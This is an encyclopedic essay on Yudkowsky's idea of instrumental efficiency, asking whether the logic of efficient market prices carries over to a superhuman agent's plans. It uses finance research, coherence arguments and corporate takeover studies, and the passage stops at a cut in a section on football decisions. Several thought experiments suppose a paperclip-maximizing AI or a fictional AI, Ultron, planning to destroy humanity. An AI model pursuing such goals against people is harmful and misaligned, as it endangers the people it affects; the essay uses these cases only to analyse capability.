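# From efficient prices to efficient actions: can observers fail to name a better plan for a superhuman agent?

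## What it means for an estimate or an action to be efficient

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American researcher and writer on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), proposed the concept of instrumental efficiency to describe agents far more capable than people. An agent is instrumentally efficient relative to an observer when the observer cannot name a course of action that would serve the agent's goals better than the one it takes. The concept is modeled on the efficient price in financial economics, which is a price whose errors nobody can predict. Yudkowsky extended this idea first to estimates of any kind, then to actions. The definitions appeared on Arbital, a wiki about mathematics and AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend). *Eliezer's Lost Alignment Articles / The Arbital Sequence*, a collection on the discussion forum LessWrong, dates that material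 to about 2015–2017.

Arguments about superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people in every domain, rely heavily on the second step, the claim about efficient actions. If someone predicts that such an AI would pursue its goal by a clumsy method, and a listener can think of a better one, this claim gives the listener grounds to reject the prediction. Economists have studied efficient prices for decades, but nobody has comparable experience with efficient actions outside a few games, so it matters how much of what is known about prices also applies to actions.

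### Prices whose errors nobody can predict

The efficient market hypothesis holds that the prices of securities "fully reflect" all available information. Fama (1970), in *Efficient Capital Markets*, pointed out that this phrase alone has no testable consequences, and then gave it a mathematical form. Let Φ be the information that traders hold today. Let x be the gap between tomorrow's price and the price one should expect today, given Φ and the normal return on an asset of that risk. The price is efficient with respect to Φ if E[x | Φ] = 0, meaning that the gap averages zero for anyone who knows only Φ. Fama called this a "fair game", because no trading rule based on Φ alone then has an expected return above the normal one. The gap can still be large. If a share loses a third of its value overnight, yesterday's price was badly wrong, but it was still efficient with respect to Φ if nothing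 in Φ gave traders reason to expect the loss. Rises and falls also need not be equally likely, since a high chance of a small gain can offset a low chance of a large loss.

Even Fama, the hypothesis's best-known defender, does not believe it is literally true. He described it in 1970 as an extreme null hypothesis, and in *Efficient Capital Markets: II* (1991) he called the extreme version "surely false", since gathering information and trading on it both cost money. In the version he thought sensible, prices reflect information up to the point where acting on it is no longer profitable. How well the hypothesis holds also depends on the horizon. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Trendspotting in asset markets* (2013), nobody can forecast stock and bond prices over days or weeks, but their broad course over three to five years is quite predictable. Economists disagree about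 whether the long-run pattern comes from mistaken prices or from changes in the reward that investors demand for risk, and no test can separate the two without assuming a model of normal returns. The market example is therefore firmest for short-run prices of heavily traded assets, where traders who spot a predictable error remove it by betting against it.

### Efficient for whom, and at what

The information set Φ is always somebody's information. In an interview with Joseph Walker, *Eugene Fama — For Whom is the Market Efficient?*, Fama preferred the question "who is it efficient for?" to the question of how efficient markets are. A price is efficient for almost everybody, because they know nothing it does not already incorporate, but the same price is not efficient for company insiders, who have information it leaves out. *Inadequate Equilibria* (Yudkowsky, 2017) also defines efficiency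 relative to what a person can know, describing an efficient stock price as neither too low nor too high "relative to anything you can possibly know".

The observer must also be able to make the prediction in time. Franzoni's lecture slides *The Efficient Market Hypothesis* (2026) give an example from a model by the economists Ian Martin and Stefan Nagel. Suppose profitability raises a firm's future cash flow by one unit, but the evidence so far justifies an estimate of only 0.6. Investors will underprice profitable firms, and an analyst with more data will later find a clear pattern of errors. No investor could have profited from the pattern at the time, so it does not count against the market's efficiency.

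Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* also defines efficiency relative to an observer, but restricts it to a domain. An agent is epistemically efficient, relative to you and within a domain, if you cannot predict the direction in which its estimates are biased. The standard example is the number of hydrogen atoms in a star. A superintelligence would not know the exact figure, and its estimate would be off by some amount. But you should not expect it to guess 10% too high, because it could follow whatever reasoning led you to that prediction and subtract the 10% itself.

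This argument is plausible, but it assumes, as Arbital acknowledges, that the agent can learn a model of the world at least as accurate as any that a human or a human institution uses. Otherwise, the truth might sometimes lie among hypotheses that people consider and the agent does not. A commenter on the article tried to turn the argument into a proof by reasoning that a superintelligence would correct any bias it knew of and is by definition better than people at predicting its own remaining errors, so people can never predict an error that it has missed. The second premise assumes nearly all of the conclusion. Anyone who doubts that a very capable agent would be efficient everywhere will also doubt that it predicts its own errors better than every person does on every subject.

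Instrumental efficiency applies the same standard to what an agent does. The agent's strategy must achieve at least as much, by the agent's own preferences, as the best strategy you can think of within the domain. The usual example is a strong chess player. *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses the former world champion Magnus Carlsen. When Carlsen makes a move that looks bad to an ordinary player, the sensible response is to look at the board again and find out what one has missed. Carlsen is efficient relative to most people but not relative to Stockfish, a chess program that beats every human. The gap in skill has to be wide enough that an apparent mistake makes the observer doubt the objection rather than the move. A moderately stronger opponent will win most games but still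 make blunders that the weaker player correctly identifies. Efficiency is also specific to a domain, so Carlsen's skill at chess gives no reason to defer to him in the same way about tax law.

### The claim about actions, written out

Let O be an observer and N the nameable set, meaning all the policies that O could think of and state. A policy is a rule for acting that includes what to do as events unfold. Let U measure how far an outcome meets the agent's goals, and let p be the policy that the agent follows. The agent is instrumentally efficient relative to O, within a domain, if

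E[U(p′)] ≤ E[U(p)] for every p′ in N.

E is an expected value, an average over outcomes weighted by their probabilities, so the formula has no definite meaning until we decide whose probabilities to use. Arbital's wording, which allows "utility or expected utility", doesn't specify whose. There are three candidates, and they lead to different conclusions.

Suppose an agent that makes paperclips wrongly believes that a nearby iron mine is exhausted. Ignoring the mine is the best policy by the agent's own probabilities, so the agent passes the test even though an observer who has seen the ore can name a better policy. Efficiency in this sense is little more than consistency, and a thoroughly deluded agent could have it. Using O's probabilities instead creates a different problem. If O believes in astrology, O can name a plan that seems better on astrological grounds, and the agent fails the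 test because of O's mistake.

From here on, "expected" means expected by the true odds, averaged over all the situations that O, with the knowledge and skill O has, cannot tell apart. O's knowledge includes the fact that the agent chose p. To see why the averaging is needed, suppose a safe has a six-digit code that neither the agent nor O knows. O can recite all million codes, so for any fixed code, some policy in N beats almost anything the agent might try first. This is no reason to criticize the agent, because O has no idea which policy it is. Similarly, a chess beginner can name every legal move, including the best one, without knowing which is best. Averaged over all the codes, each guess has one chance in a million of opening the safe, and none beats the agent's. If O has watched the owner type in the code, O can tell the situations apart and has a better plan, so the agent is not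 efficient relative to O, just as a share price is not efficient relative to an insider.

This reading is close to Fama's condition, in which a trader may use only the information in Φ, and whether using it is profitable depends on actual frequencies. It also fits the supplement's wording, by which Alice is instrumentally efficient relative to Bob if Bob cannot predict any of the ways in which Alice fails to reach her goals. An experimenter can test for efficiency in this sense by gathering many cases in which O preferred some other policy to the agent's, playing both out, and comparing the average results.

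Similarly, if v is the agent's estimate and V the true quantity, epistemic efficiency requires E[V − v | what O knows] = 0. Unlike the condition on actions, this formula has no N, the set of rivals that the agent's policy has to match, and no U, which represents the agent's goals. A companion page, If Anyone Builds It's *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, explains that one can score any forecast against the single reality it concerns, whereas two equally skilled generals on opposite sides of a war are trying to bring about different things. An observer who thinks that a general has blundered may have misjudged the battle or what the general wanted.

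### How the claim works in an argument

The concept of efficiency is most often applied to the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary agent that wants only as many paperclips as possible. Suppose somebody argues that a very capable maximizer would do X, which would produce a million paperclips, and O thinks of Y, which O estimates would produce one and a half million. If the maximizer is efficient relative to O, then O should expect it not to do X. But O should not predict Y either, since the maximizer may have found a third plan, better than both, that O never thought of.

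If the maximizer does X anyway, then Y was worse than O estimated or X was better, and the errors in O's two estimates must add up to at least half a million paperclips. Arbital advises against dwelling on these cases and recommends answering simply that the maximizer would not do X, because Y makes more paperclips. Its reason is that someone who keeps looking for ways X might be right is usually defending an idea that had little support to begin with. All of this assumes that the agent is efficient. When a real system's abilities are in doubt, its doing X is also some evidence that it made a mistake, and how much O should trust the objection that Y is better depends on how often such objections have been right before.

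The supplement applies the inference to the film *Avengers: Age of Ultron*, in which a supposedly brilliant AI sets out to destroy humanity by fixing rockets to a city, lifting it into the sky and dropping it. The supplement argues that if much of the audience can think of a surer method, a dangerously capable AI could too, and so would not do what the plot describes. In December 2024 Yudkowsky and Soares asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model of that year, whether the villain had more effective options, and it produced a long list. This is weak evidence about superintelligence, but it does illustrate that noticing a bad plan takes much less ability than carrying out a good one.

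Yudkowsky illustrated the inference in Arbital's *Time-machine metaphor for efficient agents* by replacing a mind that thinks about paperclips with a time machine attached to an output channel. The machine checks how many paperclips would result from each possible output and emits the output that leads to the most. People who picture a mind tend to imagine persuading it, perhaps by pointing out that humans would make useful trading partners. No one tries to persuade a time machine, so the question becomes which future actually contains more paperclips.

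The time machine picture helps correct that one habit, but it is a poor guide to an agent's abilities. A time machine could find a 4096-bit encryption key at once because it would see which key works, and no agent with finite computing power could count on doing the same. It also examines every possible output, so the picture leaves out how an actual agent would think of a good plan. The time machine and an efficient agent are alike in that neither shows a quirk the observer can detect. Someone playing a chess engine from 1985 might notice that it moved its queen more often than winning required. An unaided amateur playing an engine from 2015 could find no such tendency, and could explain its moves only by saying that they were likely to win.

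One commenter on the Arbital definitions doubted that efficiency deserves so much attention. The commenter argued that discussions of AI usually concern systems that surpass people in some ways, and that neither the danger nor the economic value of a system changes abruptly once it surpasses them in every way. The objection is fair against efficiency relative to all of humanity in all domains, but weaker against the modest version, which compares one agent with one observer at one kind of task. A respondent in the same thread agreed that people often assume efficiency where a weaker property would do, but defended the concept, partly because it has "understandable precedents in market prices and in superhuman game-playing".

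### Whether markets offer a precedent for actions

The article above that thread takes a stricter view, stating that asset markets have no analogue of instrumental efficiency because prices "do not directly select among strategic options". A share price estimates what a company is worth, but somebody else has to run the company. In Arbital's example, someone spends a hundred million dollars to guarantee a busy market and has that market design a liquid fluoride thorium reactor. Before trading starts, an engineer announces a design and says what it is worth. If markets were instrumentally efficient, we could be sure that either the market's final design would be worth at least that much or the engineer had overvalued the first one. Nobody has worked out how to get such a guarantee from the efficient market hypothesis.

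The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* does not make this distinction. It explains how a stock market absorbs what traders know, defines epistemic and instrumental efficiency, and then refers to the whole as "this generalization of efficient market prices", which it says belongs in textbooks. The two works disagree less than this suggests, because the supplement always uses the market to illustrate efficient prediction and Carlsen or Stockfish to illustrate efficient action. The companion page divides its examples in the same way, and neither work describes a market that chooses actions well.

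The supplement extends from prices to plans the idea that something can be imperfect even though you can't point out its mistakes. This is true of prices because people who find a predictable error can make money by correcting it. It might become true of an agent's plans for some other reason, or it might not be true of them at all. That leaves open what the market example supports about plans.

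## What trading corrects in a price and what it leaves alone

Suppose a company will close in three months and pay its shareholders $50 per share. Most traders have misread its accounts, so the share trades at $45, but one trader has read them correctly. Other people are offering a thousand shares at $45, another thousand at $46, and so on. The trader buys everything on offer below $50, which comes to 5,000 shares for $235,000. The next shares would cost what they will pay out, so the trader stops, and the market price is now $50. When the company closes, the trader collects $250,000, a profit of $15,000.

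The trader was buying to make money, but the purchases also removed the error, because each one used up the cheapest remaining offers. Anyone who reads the accounts correctly a day later will find nothing left to earn. The supplement to If Anyone Builds It gives a similar example about Nintendo. If nobody in finance had heard of Super Mario and the shares cost a dollar, the first hedge fund to find out would push the price up by buying. An uncle who buys at $14.81 because he enjoys the game is far too late to profit from knowing about it. Yudkowsky and Soares would have preferred the name "inexploitable prices hypothesis", since the theory is only that certain prices are hard to exploit, and people often take "efficient" to mean wise or just.

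### What the correction depended on

This worked only because four things were true. The error was in one public number, which could only be too low or too high. The trader could act alone, without persuading the company or the other traders. The same trade that earned the profit also removed the error. The payout showed who was right, so the person with the better estimate profited even if everyone else disagreed until the last day.

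Where one of these conditions is missing, errors can last. Nobody can sell a particular house short, which would mean borrowing it, selling it and buying it back later for less. Someone who thinks the house is overpriced can only decline to buy it, which does little to stop a more enthusiastic buyer from paying too much. But anyone with the money can buy an underpriced house. Housing markets can therefore contain many overpriced houses and few bargains.

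Correcting a pricing error can also become too expensive before the error is gone. Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Limits of Arbitrage*, imagined two identical futures contracts on German government bonds, one selling for 240,000 marks in London and the other for 245,000 in Frankfurt. An arbitrageur buys the London contract, sells the Frankfurt one and deposits 6,500 marks as security. If both prices move to 242,500, the arbitrageur collects 2,500 marks from each exchange. But if the Frankfurt price first climbs to 250,000, the arbitrageur immediately owes that exchange 5,000 marks. An arbitrageur who can't raise the money must close the trade at a loss, despite having been right that the two contracts were mispriced.

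Most professional arbitrageurs invest other people's money, and clients who see a loss without understanding the trade may withdraw just when the opportunity is largest. In Shleifer and Vishny's model, the price of an asset is V − S + F, where V is its true value, S is how far pessimistic traders undervalue it, and F is the money arbitrageurs have put into it. With V = 50, S = 8 and F = 3, the price is 45. If S then grows to 12 and withdrawals cut F to 1, the price falls to 39. The error grows from 5 to 11, even though the arbitrageurs knew the true value throughout.

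Traders also seem to correct prices far more when they are paid quickly. On Polymarket, where people bet on future events by trading shares in the possible outcomes, a full set of shares covering every outcome pays exactly $1, so anyone who can buy the set for 97 cents is sure to make 3 cents. Saguillo (2025), in *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, estimated that traders had made about $40 million from contradictions between prices, either within one market or across related ones. *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets* (2026) separates the contradictions that traders could turn into cash at once, through a conversion facility on the site, from those that required them to hold a full set until the event was over. Traders earned an estimated $1.086 million from the first kind and only $32,000 from the second. The second figure could also be small because there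 were few errors of that kind to exploit.

Trading can enforce this sort of consistency very thoroughly. *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets* (2026) reports only seven exploitable episodes during games, from more than 75 million snapshots of offers in 3,042 professional basketball markets. But arbitrage only makes the two teams' prices add up to a dollar. Prices of sixty and forty cents do that as well as seventy and thirty, so somebody who knows more about basketball has to take a risk to correct a wrong split.

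### The same conditions applied to a plan

Suppose an agent that wants paperclips decides to build its factory beside a port, and an observer knows that a site beside the railway would yield 10% more paperclips. No public number shows this error. The agent may not have announced its plan, and even if it has, a plan, unlike a price, can't be too high or too low. To find the error, someone has to think of a specific better plan.

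The observer cannot act alone either, because only the agent, or someone with power over it, can move the factory. The observer can advise the agent but must persuade it to act, whereas a share trader doesn't have to persuade anyone. (Traders who dislike a company's plans do have a rough way to correct them, which is to buy the whole company and replace its managers.) The observer also gains nothing from giving good advice unless the agent chooses to reward it, because the extra paperclips go to the agent.

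In the share market, a trade that profits from an error also removes it, but an outsider can sometimes profit from a bad plan without correcting it. The observer might buy land around the port and sell it to the agent at a markup, but the agent would still build the factory in the wrong place. Similarly, a chess player who captures a carelessly placed queen gains from the blunder but does not undo it.

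Settlement works only in part. Everyone can count the paperclips the factory makes once it opens, but nobody will see how many a factory at the railway site would have made. The share trader's claim, by contrast, was about a single future number, which the payout revealed.

The agent is in a better position than the observer. It can change its plan without asking anyone, it keeps the gain, and the change removes the error. But errors in a heavily traded share price rarely last because thousands of people are looking for them, some with knowledge that few others have, and any of them can push the price toward the right level. Only the agent can correct its plan, so it must either find the better plan itself or recognize it when somebody suggests it. Unless its designers have built in some competition among proposals, such as an auction, confidence in its plans has to come from evidence about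 its ability, just as confidence in Carlsen's moves comes from his record.

Trading at inconsistent prices is one kind of mistake that outsiders can reliably profit from. If an agent sells steel for $2 a kilo and buys the same steel for $3, anyone can repeatedly buy from it and sell back to it. In a market, this trading would close the gap. With a single agent, the gap closes only when the agent notices or runs out of money. Agents with this fault should therefore be rare among those that control much wealth, but this doesn't show that the remaining agents choose well.

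### Refusing bad trades and taking good ones

That inference fails because an agent that refuses every trade never loses by trading, but never gains either. Suppose an agent can swap one mushroom for one pepper, and one pepper for two mushrooms. It loses nothing by refusing both offers, but it would gain a mushroom by accepting both. A system is weakly efficient if nobody can drain its resources through a series of trades. It is strongly efficient if it also takes sure gains, such as the extra mushroom.

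John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argued to Soares that markets are efficient only in the weak sense. Soares published a stylized account of their conversation, which Wentworth said did not misrepresent his views in any important way. Wentworth pointed out that a market's response to an offer can depend on who owns what. Suppose Alice likes peppers and Bob likes mushrooms. A market made up of the two will trade mushrooms for peppers when Alice owns nearly everything, but will refuse the same trade when Bob owns nearly everything, even if the total amount of each food is the same. Soares answered that this looks inconsistent only if you count totals, because the market might still have consistent preferences about which person holds which goods.

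Wentworth then described two offers in those terms. Alice refuses the first because she would lose 1 pepper, while Bob would gain 2 mushrooms. Bob refuses the second because he would lose 2 mushrooms, while Alice would gain 3 peppers. Together, the offers would have left Alice with two more peppers and Bob with no change. Nobody can drain this market of resources because each person vetoes any loss, but the vetoes also block a sure gain. Wentworth concluded that a group of agents does not in general behave like a single agent. He said that competition explains why systems that control valuable resources are hard to drain, but that no equally strong pressure makes them take sure gains.

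Soares replied that competent people would not pass up the peppers. Alice and Bob would accept both offers, Alice would give Bob one of her two extra peppers, and each would end up one pepper ahead. They don't need to foresee both offers if they are willing to trade peppers and mushrooms at about one for one, because Bob can then compensate Alice for her lost pepper with one of his new mushrooms. If the rules forbid side payments, an agreement made beforehand can still let both expect to gain. Suppose the market is equally likely to receive an offer that gives Alice $1,000,000 and costs Bob $1, or the same offer with the names reversed. If they agree to accept whichever arrives, each can expect to gain almost $500,000.

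The disagreement is about whether the participants can make and keep such deals. Wentworth granted that capable and determined ones might, but added that many real systems, from bacteria to the best financial markets, are hard to exploit even though their parts coordinate poorly. Soares agreed that many existing optimizers are worse at taking sure gains than at avoiding exploitation. Wentworth later moved further toward Soares's view. He and a colleague argued that parties who keep vetoing each other's proposals can do better by signing a contract that gives up some of the vetoes, chosen at random if necessary. Their argument assumes that the parties agree about which offers are likely to arrive. Ordinary trading is thus enough for weak efficiency, but strong efficiency also requires contracts, trust and foresight, which depend more on the participants' abilities than on the price.

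The exchange also made Soares reconsider how estimates relate to actions. He had held that very good optimizers make efficient estimates, and that nobody needed to claim the reverse, that a system with efficient estimates must be a good optimizer. Afterward he wrote that this position seemed wrong, because a market of capable participants ought to act coherently too. He could now see why someone studying optimizers made of smaller optimizers might want an argument from epistemic to instrumental efficiency, but he did not supply one. Side deals do not provide that argument either, because they only help people take gains that somebody has already offered them, and the paperclip agent's problem was that it had not thought of the railway site.

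### Waste that anyone could see

Yudkowsky's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, on Arbital, gives a separate argument for expecting advanced agents to behave sensibly. It begins with someone in Berkeley who prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco, and Berkeley to San Jose, and who will pay $50 for each taxi ride to a preferred city. After three rides, this person is back in Berkeley and $150 poorer.

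Other inconsistencies do similar damage less obviously. Many people would take a sure $1 million over a 90% chance of $5 million, yet would take a 9% chance of $5 million over a 10% chance of $1 million. The second choice is the first with every chance divided by ten, so no consistent way of valuing the money produces both answers. Suppose a lottery eliminates nine in ten players before its final round, and a switch sets whether finalists get a sure $1 million or a 90% chance of $5 million. The switch starts on the sure million. Someone with both preferences would pay a penny before the lottery begins to switch to the chance of $5 million. If they reached the final round, they would pay another penny to switch back, and so would have spent two cents to return the switch to its original setting.

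Yudkowsky then argues that strong optimization tends to remove behavior like this. The agent may notice the loss, its programmers may notice it, or training may favor versions of the agent that avoid it. The missing $150 is reason enough for the correction, even without a theory of rationality. He concludes that people should not expect to predict any large inconsistency in a highly optimized agent, since any inconsistency simple enough for them to foresee would also be easy for the agent to find and eliminate.

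The conclusion covers only what people can foresee, because perfect consistency would take more computation than any real agent has. For example, an agent may give a theorem a low probability of being true, but give a higher probability to the theorem and a useful lemma both being true, because the lemma suggests a proof. These answers are inconsistent, since two statements can't be more likely to both be true than either one is alone.

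Arbital lists several ways the argument could fail. Some inconsistencies may do too little harm to be worth even a slight effort to remove. Training might produce a very capable agent without removing one particular kind of waste, if the agent also tolerates that waste. Developers might get a powerful system by running fixed algorithms on enormous computing power while preventing it from improving itself. Some unknown method of reasoning might be better than probability theory and expected utility. Finally, the argument assumes that if people cannot point to an inconsistency in advance, they should reason about the agent as though it had none. Yudkowsky knew of no relevant case where this would go wrong, but he listed it as a possible gap.

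Even without these gaps, the examples support a weaker claim than instrumental efficiency. In each, the better alternative is to do nothing, by staying in Berkeley or leaving the switch alone. An observer can see that the taxi rides were a waste without inventing a new plan, but someone has to think of the railway site.

The argument also relies very little on markets. Grace (2021), writing for the research group AI Impacts, described the main ways coherence arguments could affect a real system. The agent may have reason to reform its own preferences, the people or selection processes that produce it may make it more coherent, and coherent agents may have a competitive advantage over incoherent ones. Only competition resembles a market, and it works differently from arbitrage. Competition weakens or replaces agents that do badly overall, but it does not correct a particular mistake as soon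 as an outsider notices it.

Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, doubted that such pressures would remove every exploitable preference. He examined the argument that AI at least as capable as people will avoid exploitation and must therefore act as if it maximizes expected utility. The mathematics behind this argument requires preferences to satisfy four conditions, including continuity, but nobody has found a series of trades that guarantees a loss to an agent that violates continuity. Such an agent might pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of some disaster, the same to avoid a 0.01% risk, and so on for ever smaller risks, which is strange but does not make a loss certain.

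Bales also did not think that advanced AI would always avoid the guaranteed losses that do exist. Three company directors can each have consistent preferences while the board, voting by majority, prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Many boards still vote this way despite severe competition between companies, presumably because the weakness does them little harm or because voting has other advantages. Bales offered this only as suggestive evidence, but it bears directly on the market comparison because competition has not eliminated an exploitable procedure.

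Bales also weighed what an AI would gain and lose by making itself immune. An inconsistent preference usually does no harm until somebody knows about it, wants to exploit it and has the right goods to trade. Even a perfectly consistent agent remains open to fraud, threats and traders with better information. Becoming immune would also take effort that could go into other abilities, and calculating expected utility exactly is intractable for an agent that represents the world in fine detail. Bales judged that the drawbacks of full immunity plausibly outweigh the benefits. He accepted a weaker claim, that development will push AI toward consistency, especially in situations that are common for it and carry a serious risk of exploitation. This is close to Yudkowsky's conclusion, which concerned only inconsistencies that people could predict and that would do enough damage to be worth removing.

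Bales also objected that we would learn little from knowing that an agent maximizes expected utility, because any behavior is the best choice under some set of goals. Someone who trades an apple for a banana, the banana for a carrot and the carrot for an apple, paying a penny each time, looks just like the taxi passenger. But these trades are exactly right for someone who wants a banana at noon, a carrot at one o'clock and an apple at two. Observers therefore cannot tell whether an agent is wasting its pennies until they know something about what it wants.

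## Accurate prices beside poor decisions

Thousands of traders set the price of a large company's shares, while a few managers choose what the company does. The goal is fairly clear, since most shareholders want their shares to be worth as much as possible. Public companies therefore let us ask whether managers make good decisions when the share price is an accurate estimate of the company's value.

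Dow and Gorton (1997), in *Stock Market Efficiency and Economic Efficiency*, pointed out that researchers on efficient markets had mostly taken for granted the connection between accurate share prices and good investment decisions. They contrasted shares with fish. When fish becomes expensive, some customers buy beef instead, so the price changes who gets the fish. When a share price rises, the company receives nothing, because investors are trading with each other. Its managers still decide how much to invest, usually out of past profits, and the price affects their decision only if they learn something from it or their pay depends on it.

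### The right price for a company that never invests

Suppose a company could spend $100 million on a project that is equally likely to return $150 million or $30 million. The average return is $90 million, so a manager who knows nothing more should refuse. An outside trader could spend $1 million on research to find out which return the project will bring. If traders know that the manager invests when the share price rises, the trader can recover the cost of the research. A trader who learns that the project is good buys shares, the price goes up, the manager invests, and the company gains $50 million.

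The manager might instead ignore the share price and never invest. The project's quality then doesn't affect what the shares will pay, so no trader will spend $1 million to discover it. The price never moves, so the manager has good reason to ignore it. Everyone is acting sensibly given what the others do, but the company passes up $50 million half the time.

The share price in this second case is exactly right, because the company never invests and is priced accordingly. It even meets the strictest standard of market efficiency, which requires prices to reflect private information as well as public. Dow and Gorton proved that when information is cheap, their model has this bad equilibrium if and only if the average project loses money. Otherwise managers would invest without guidance from the share price, and traders would have a reason to study the investments. Managers in the model can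 also do research, but they leave before the project pays off, so shareholders can reward good research only through the later share price. If that price never changes, no contract can make the research worthwhile for managers.

A price can count as efficient even if it omits something that anyone could have learned for $1 million. Dow and Gorton considered a stricter definition, which would include all the information people could produce, but rejected it as unworkable. There are endless things to investigate, and nobody knows in advance which are worth the cost. This leaves a serious gap in the analogy with plans, because a good planner must decide what to find out, while an efficient price only has to reflect what people already know.

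In Dow and Gorton's model, a bank could do the same job without a share price by hiring loan officers to assess projects before and after the manager chooses. The bank avoids the bad equilibrium because it both hires the loan officers and sets the manager's pay, so nobody has to wait for anyone else to start. Dow and Gorton concluded that theory alone cannot rank banks and stock markets.

### Prices that predict but do not advise

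Bond, Edmans and Goldstein (2012), in *The Real Effects of Financial Markets*, named two kinds of price efficiency. Forecasting price efficiency is how accurately a price predicts an asset's value. Revelatory price efficiency is how well it reveals what someone needs to know to make the best decision. A price can predict value accurately without revealing that information, even when traders know everything relevant.

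Suppose a government will rescue a bank only if the bank is close to collapse. Shares in a slightly weak bank, which needs no help, are worth $20. Shares in a badly damaged bank are worth $5 without a rescue and $20 with one. If traders know each bank's condition and expect the government to act correctly, they will pay $20 for either. The price predicts the value of the shares perfectly, but an official who looks only at the price can't tell which bank to rescue. The official needs some independent information, as does a board that uses the share price to decide whether to fire a manager.

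Traders may also choose not to trade on what they know about a bad plan because they expect somebody to fix it. Suppose a company's shares trade at $80 while its manager prepares a purchase that will cut their value to $60. One trader knows this and sells borrowed shares at an average of $75, which pushes the price down to $70. The manager notices the fall and cancels the purchase, the shares go back to $80, and the trader loses $5 on each. A trader who foresaw this would not have sold. Unlike in ordinary arbitrage, correcting the error removes the trader's profit. Good news doesn't cause this problem, because a manager who responds to a rising price by expanding a good project makes the trader's shares worth even more.

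Managers can still learn from prices. Bond and colleagues cite evidence that companies sometimes abandon an acquisition after the market reacts badly to the announcement. Bai, Philippon and Savov (2013), in *Have Financial Markets Become More Informative?*, found that since 1960 share prices have become better at predicting company cash flows three to five years ahead. Prices also became better at predicting investment, and investment at predicting cash flows, which suggests that prices now carry more of the information managers need. Accurate prices can therefore lead to better decisions, but this depends on who uses them and why.

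### Mistakes that traders know about

A company's share price often jumps when it drops a chief executive or policy that traders have long thought bad. Arbital uses this pattern to argue that companies are not instrumentally efficient. If the shares would be worth $100 under a competent chief executive and $80 under the present one, and traders see a 10% chance of a replacement, the price should be about $82. Someone who buys in the hope of a replacement gets no bargain, since the price already reflects that chance. The price can therefore be accurate for years while the company keeps making the same mistake.

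The jump shows only that traders expect the change to help. Still, as Arbital observes, people readily believe stories about companies making obvious mistakes but would doubt one about a large, predictable error in short-run share prices. No standard economic theory says that companies choose the best available policy. If such a theory were true, a buyer could get the best nuclear plant design anyone can imagine just by contracting to pay a company according to the quality of its design.

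Arbital set out to reject the claim that corporations are already superintelligences. A commenter replied that people who compare AI with corporations are usually thinking of how hard it is to give either one the right goals, which doesn't depend on efficiency. The reply is reasonable, but it doesn't address the evidence about company decisions.

Yudkowsky's favorite case in *Inadequate Equilibria* is the Bank of Japan. Economists he followed had argued for years that the bank was creating too little money and that this was costing Japan trillions of dollars of output. Yudkowsky agreed, although this meant believing he knew better than the central bank of a rich country. He thought this much more plausible than knowing better than the stock market. The officials who set the policy would not have become rich by improving it, and outsiders who saw the error could not make money by correcting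 it. A trader who expected the policy to continue could only price Japanese shares accordingly.

In 2013 the bank, under a new governor, set out to double the money supply. Yudkowsky reported that the economy, which had been trending downward, then grew by 2.3% after adjusting for inflation. This is weak evidence that the old policy was wrong, because Japan's output had also grown in 2012, the government raised its own spending in 2013, and growth stalled the next year after a sales tax increase. The earlier officials also may not have been failing by their own standards, since they may have cared more about avoiding inflation than about growth. The point about incentives doesn't depend on whether this policy was bad, because it explains how a bad policy could last.

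### Buying the company to change its plan

Outsiders have one way to profit from correcting a company's plan, and it is the closest equivalent to arbitrage on plans. If the shares trade at $80 but would be worth $100 under better management, an investor can buy the company, replace the managers and keep the difference.

In *Takeover Bids, the Free-Rider Problem, and the Theory of the Corporation* (1980), Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart explained why a takeover may fail even when everyone agrees that it would improve the company. Suppose the investor offers $90 per share, and each share will be worth $100 if the bid succeeds. A small shareholder, whose few shares will not decide the outcome, reasons that it is better to keep them and let others sell. If all the shareholders reason this way, the bid fails. To succeed, the investor must offer the full $100, which leaves no gain to pay for the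 research, the lawyers and the work of reform.

Grossman and Hart's solution was to let a successful bidder take some value from shareholders who refuse to sell, perhaps by having the company sell its assets to the bidder cheaply. If an unsold share would then be worth only $88, an offer of $90 will succeed. The investor can also buy shares quietly before bidding. In a company with a million shares, buying 50,000 at $80 would earn a $1 million profit when the price reached $100. Takeovers do happen, but the bidder keeps little of the gain. Michael Jensen and Richard Ruback's review, *The Market for Corporate Control* (1983), put the average gain from a successful public offer at about 30% for the target's shareholders and 4% for the bidder's.

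Activist investors take a cheaper approach, buying a small part of a company and pressing its managers to sell a division, return cash or accept new directors. *Hedge Fund Activism, Corporate Governance, and Firm Performance* (Alon Brav and colleagues, 2008) studied campaigns by American hedge funds from 2001 to 2006. The targets' shares rose about 7% more than the market around the announcement and did not fall back over the following year. The funds achieved all or part of what they wanted about two-thirds of the time. If bad plans were as rare as bad prices, the funds should have found few plans worth changing.

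The long-run benefits are less certain. In *Long-Term Economic Consequences of Hedge Fund Activist Interventions* (2019), Ed deHaan, David Larcker and Charles McClure found that the smallest fifth of targets accounted for the average gain in long-term returns. When they weighted companies by size, the gain was indistinguishable from zero. So activists may often be wrong about large companies, or traders may be too optimistic about what activists can do.

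Correcting a company's decisions through an activist campaign is slow and expensive. An activist who owns 6% of a billion-dollar company and raises its value by 7% creates $70 million but receives only $4.2 million of it, while paying for the whole campaign. The activist must also win over directors or other shareholders. Errors smaller than the cost of a campaign will remain unless the managers find them.

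### Fourth downs and the odds on the same games

Company decisions are hard to judge because outsiders rarely know what the managers knew. Professional American football has much better records and a simpler goal, winning the game. A team has four attempts, called downs, to advance ten yards. On the fourth, it can try once more (going for it), but if it falls short, the other team gets the ball where the play ended. It can instead punt, which means kicking the ball far downfield, or attempt a field goal, a kick between the posts worth three points.

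Romer (2005), in *Do Firms Maximize?*, used these choices to test whether competition makes organizations choose well. Coaches earned about $3 million a year, and more than a fifth of them lost or left their jobs each year. The same decision comes up constantly, and every team can see what the others do. Romer used 732 games from the 1998 to 2000 seasons to estimate, in points, the value of having the ball at each place on the field. He used only the first quarter, when teams have little reason to play for anything except points. Teams so rarely went for it on fourth down that he estimated their chances of success from third-down plays.

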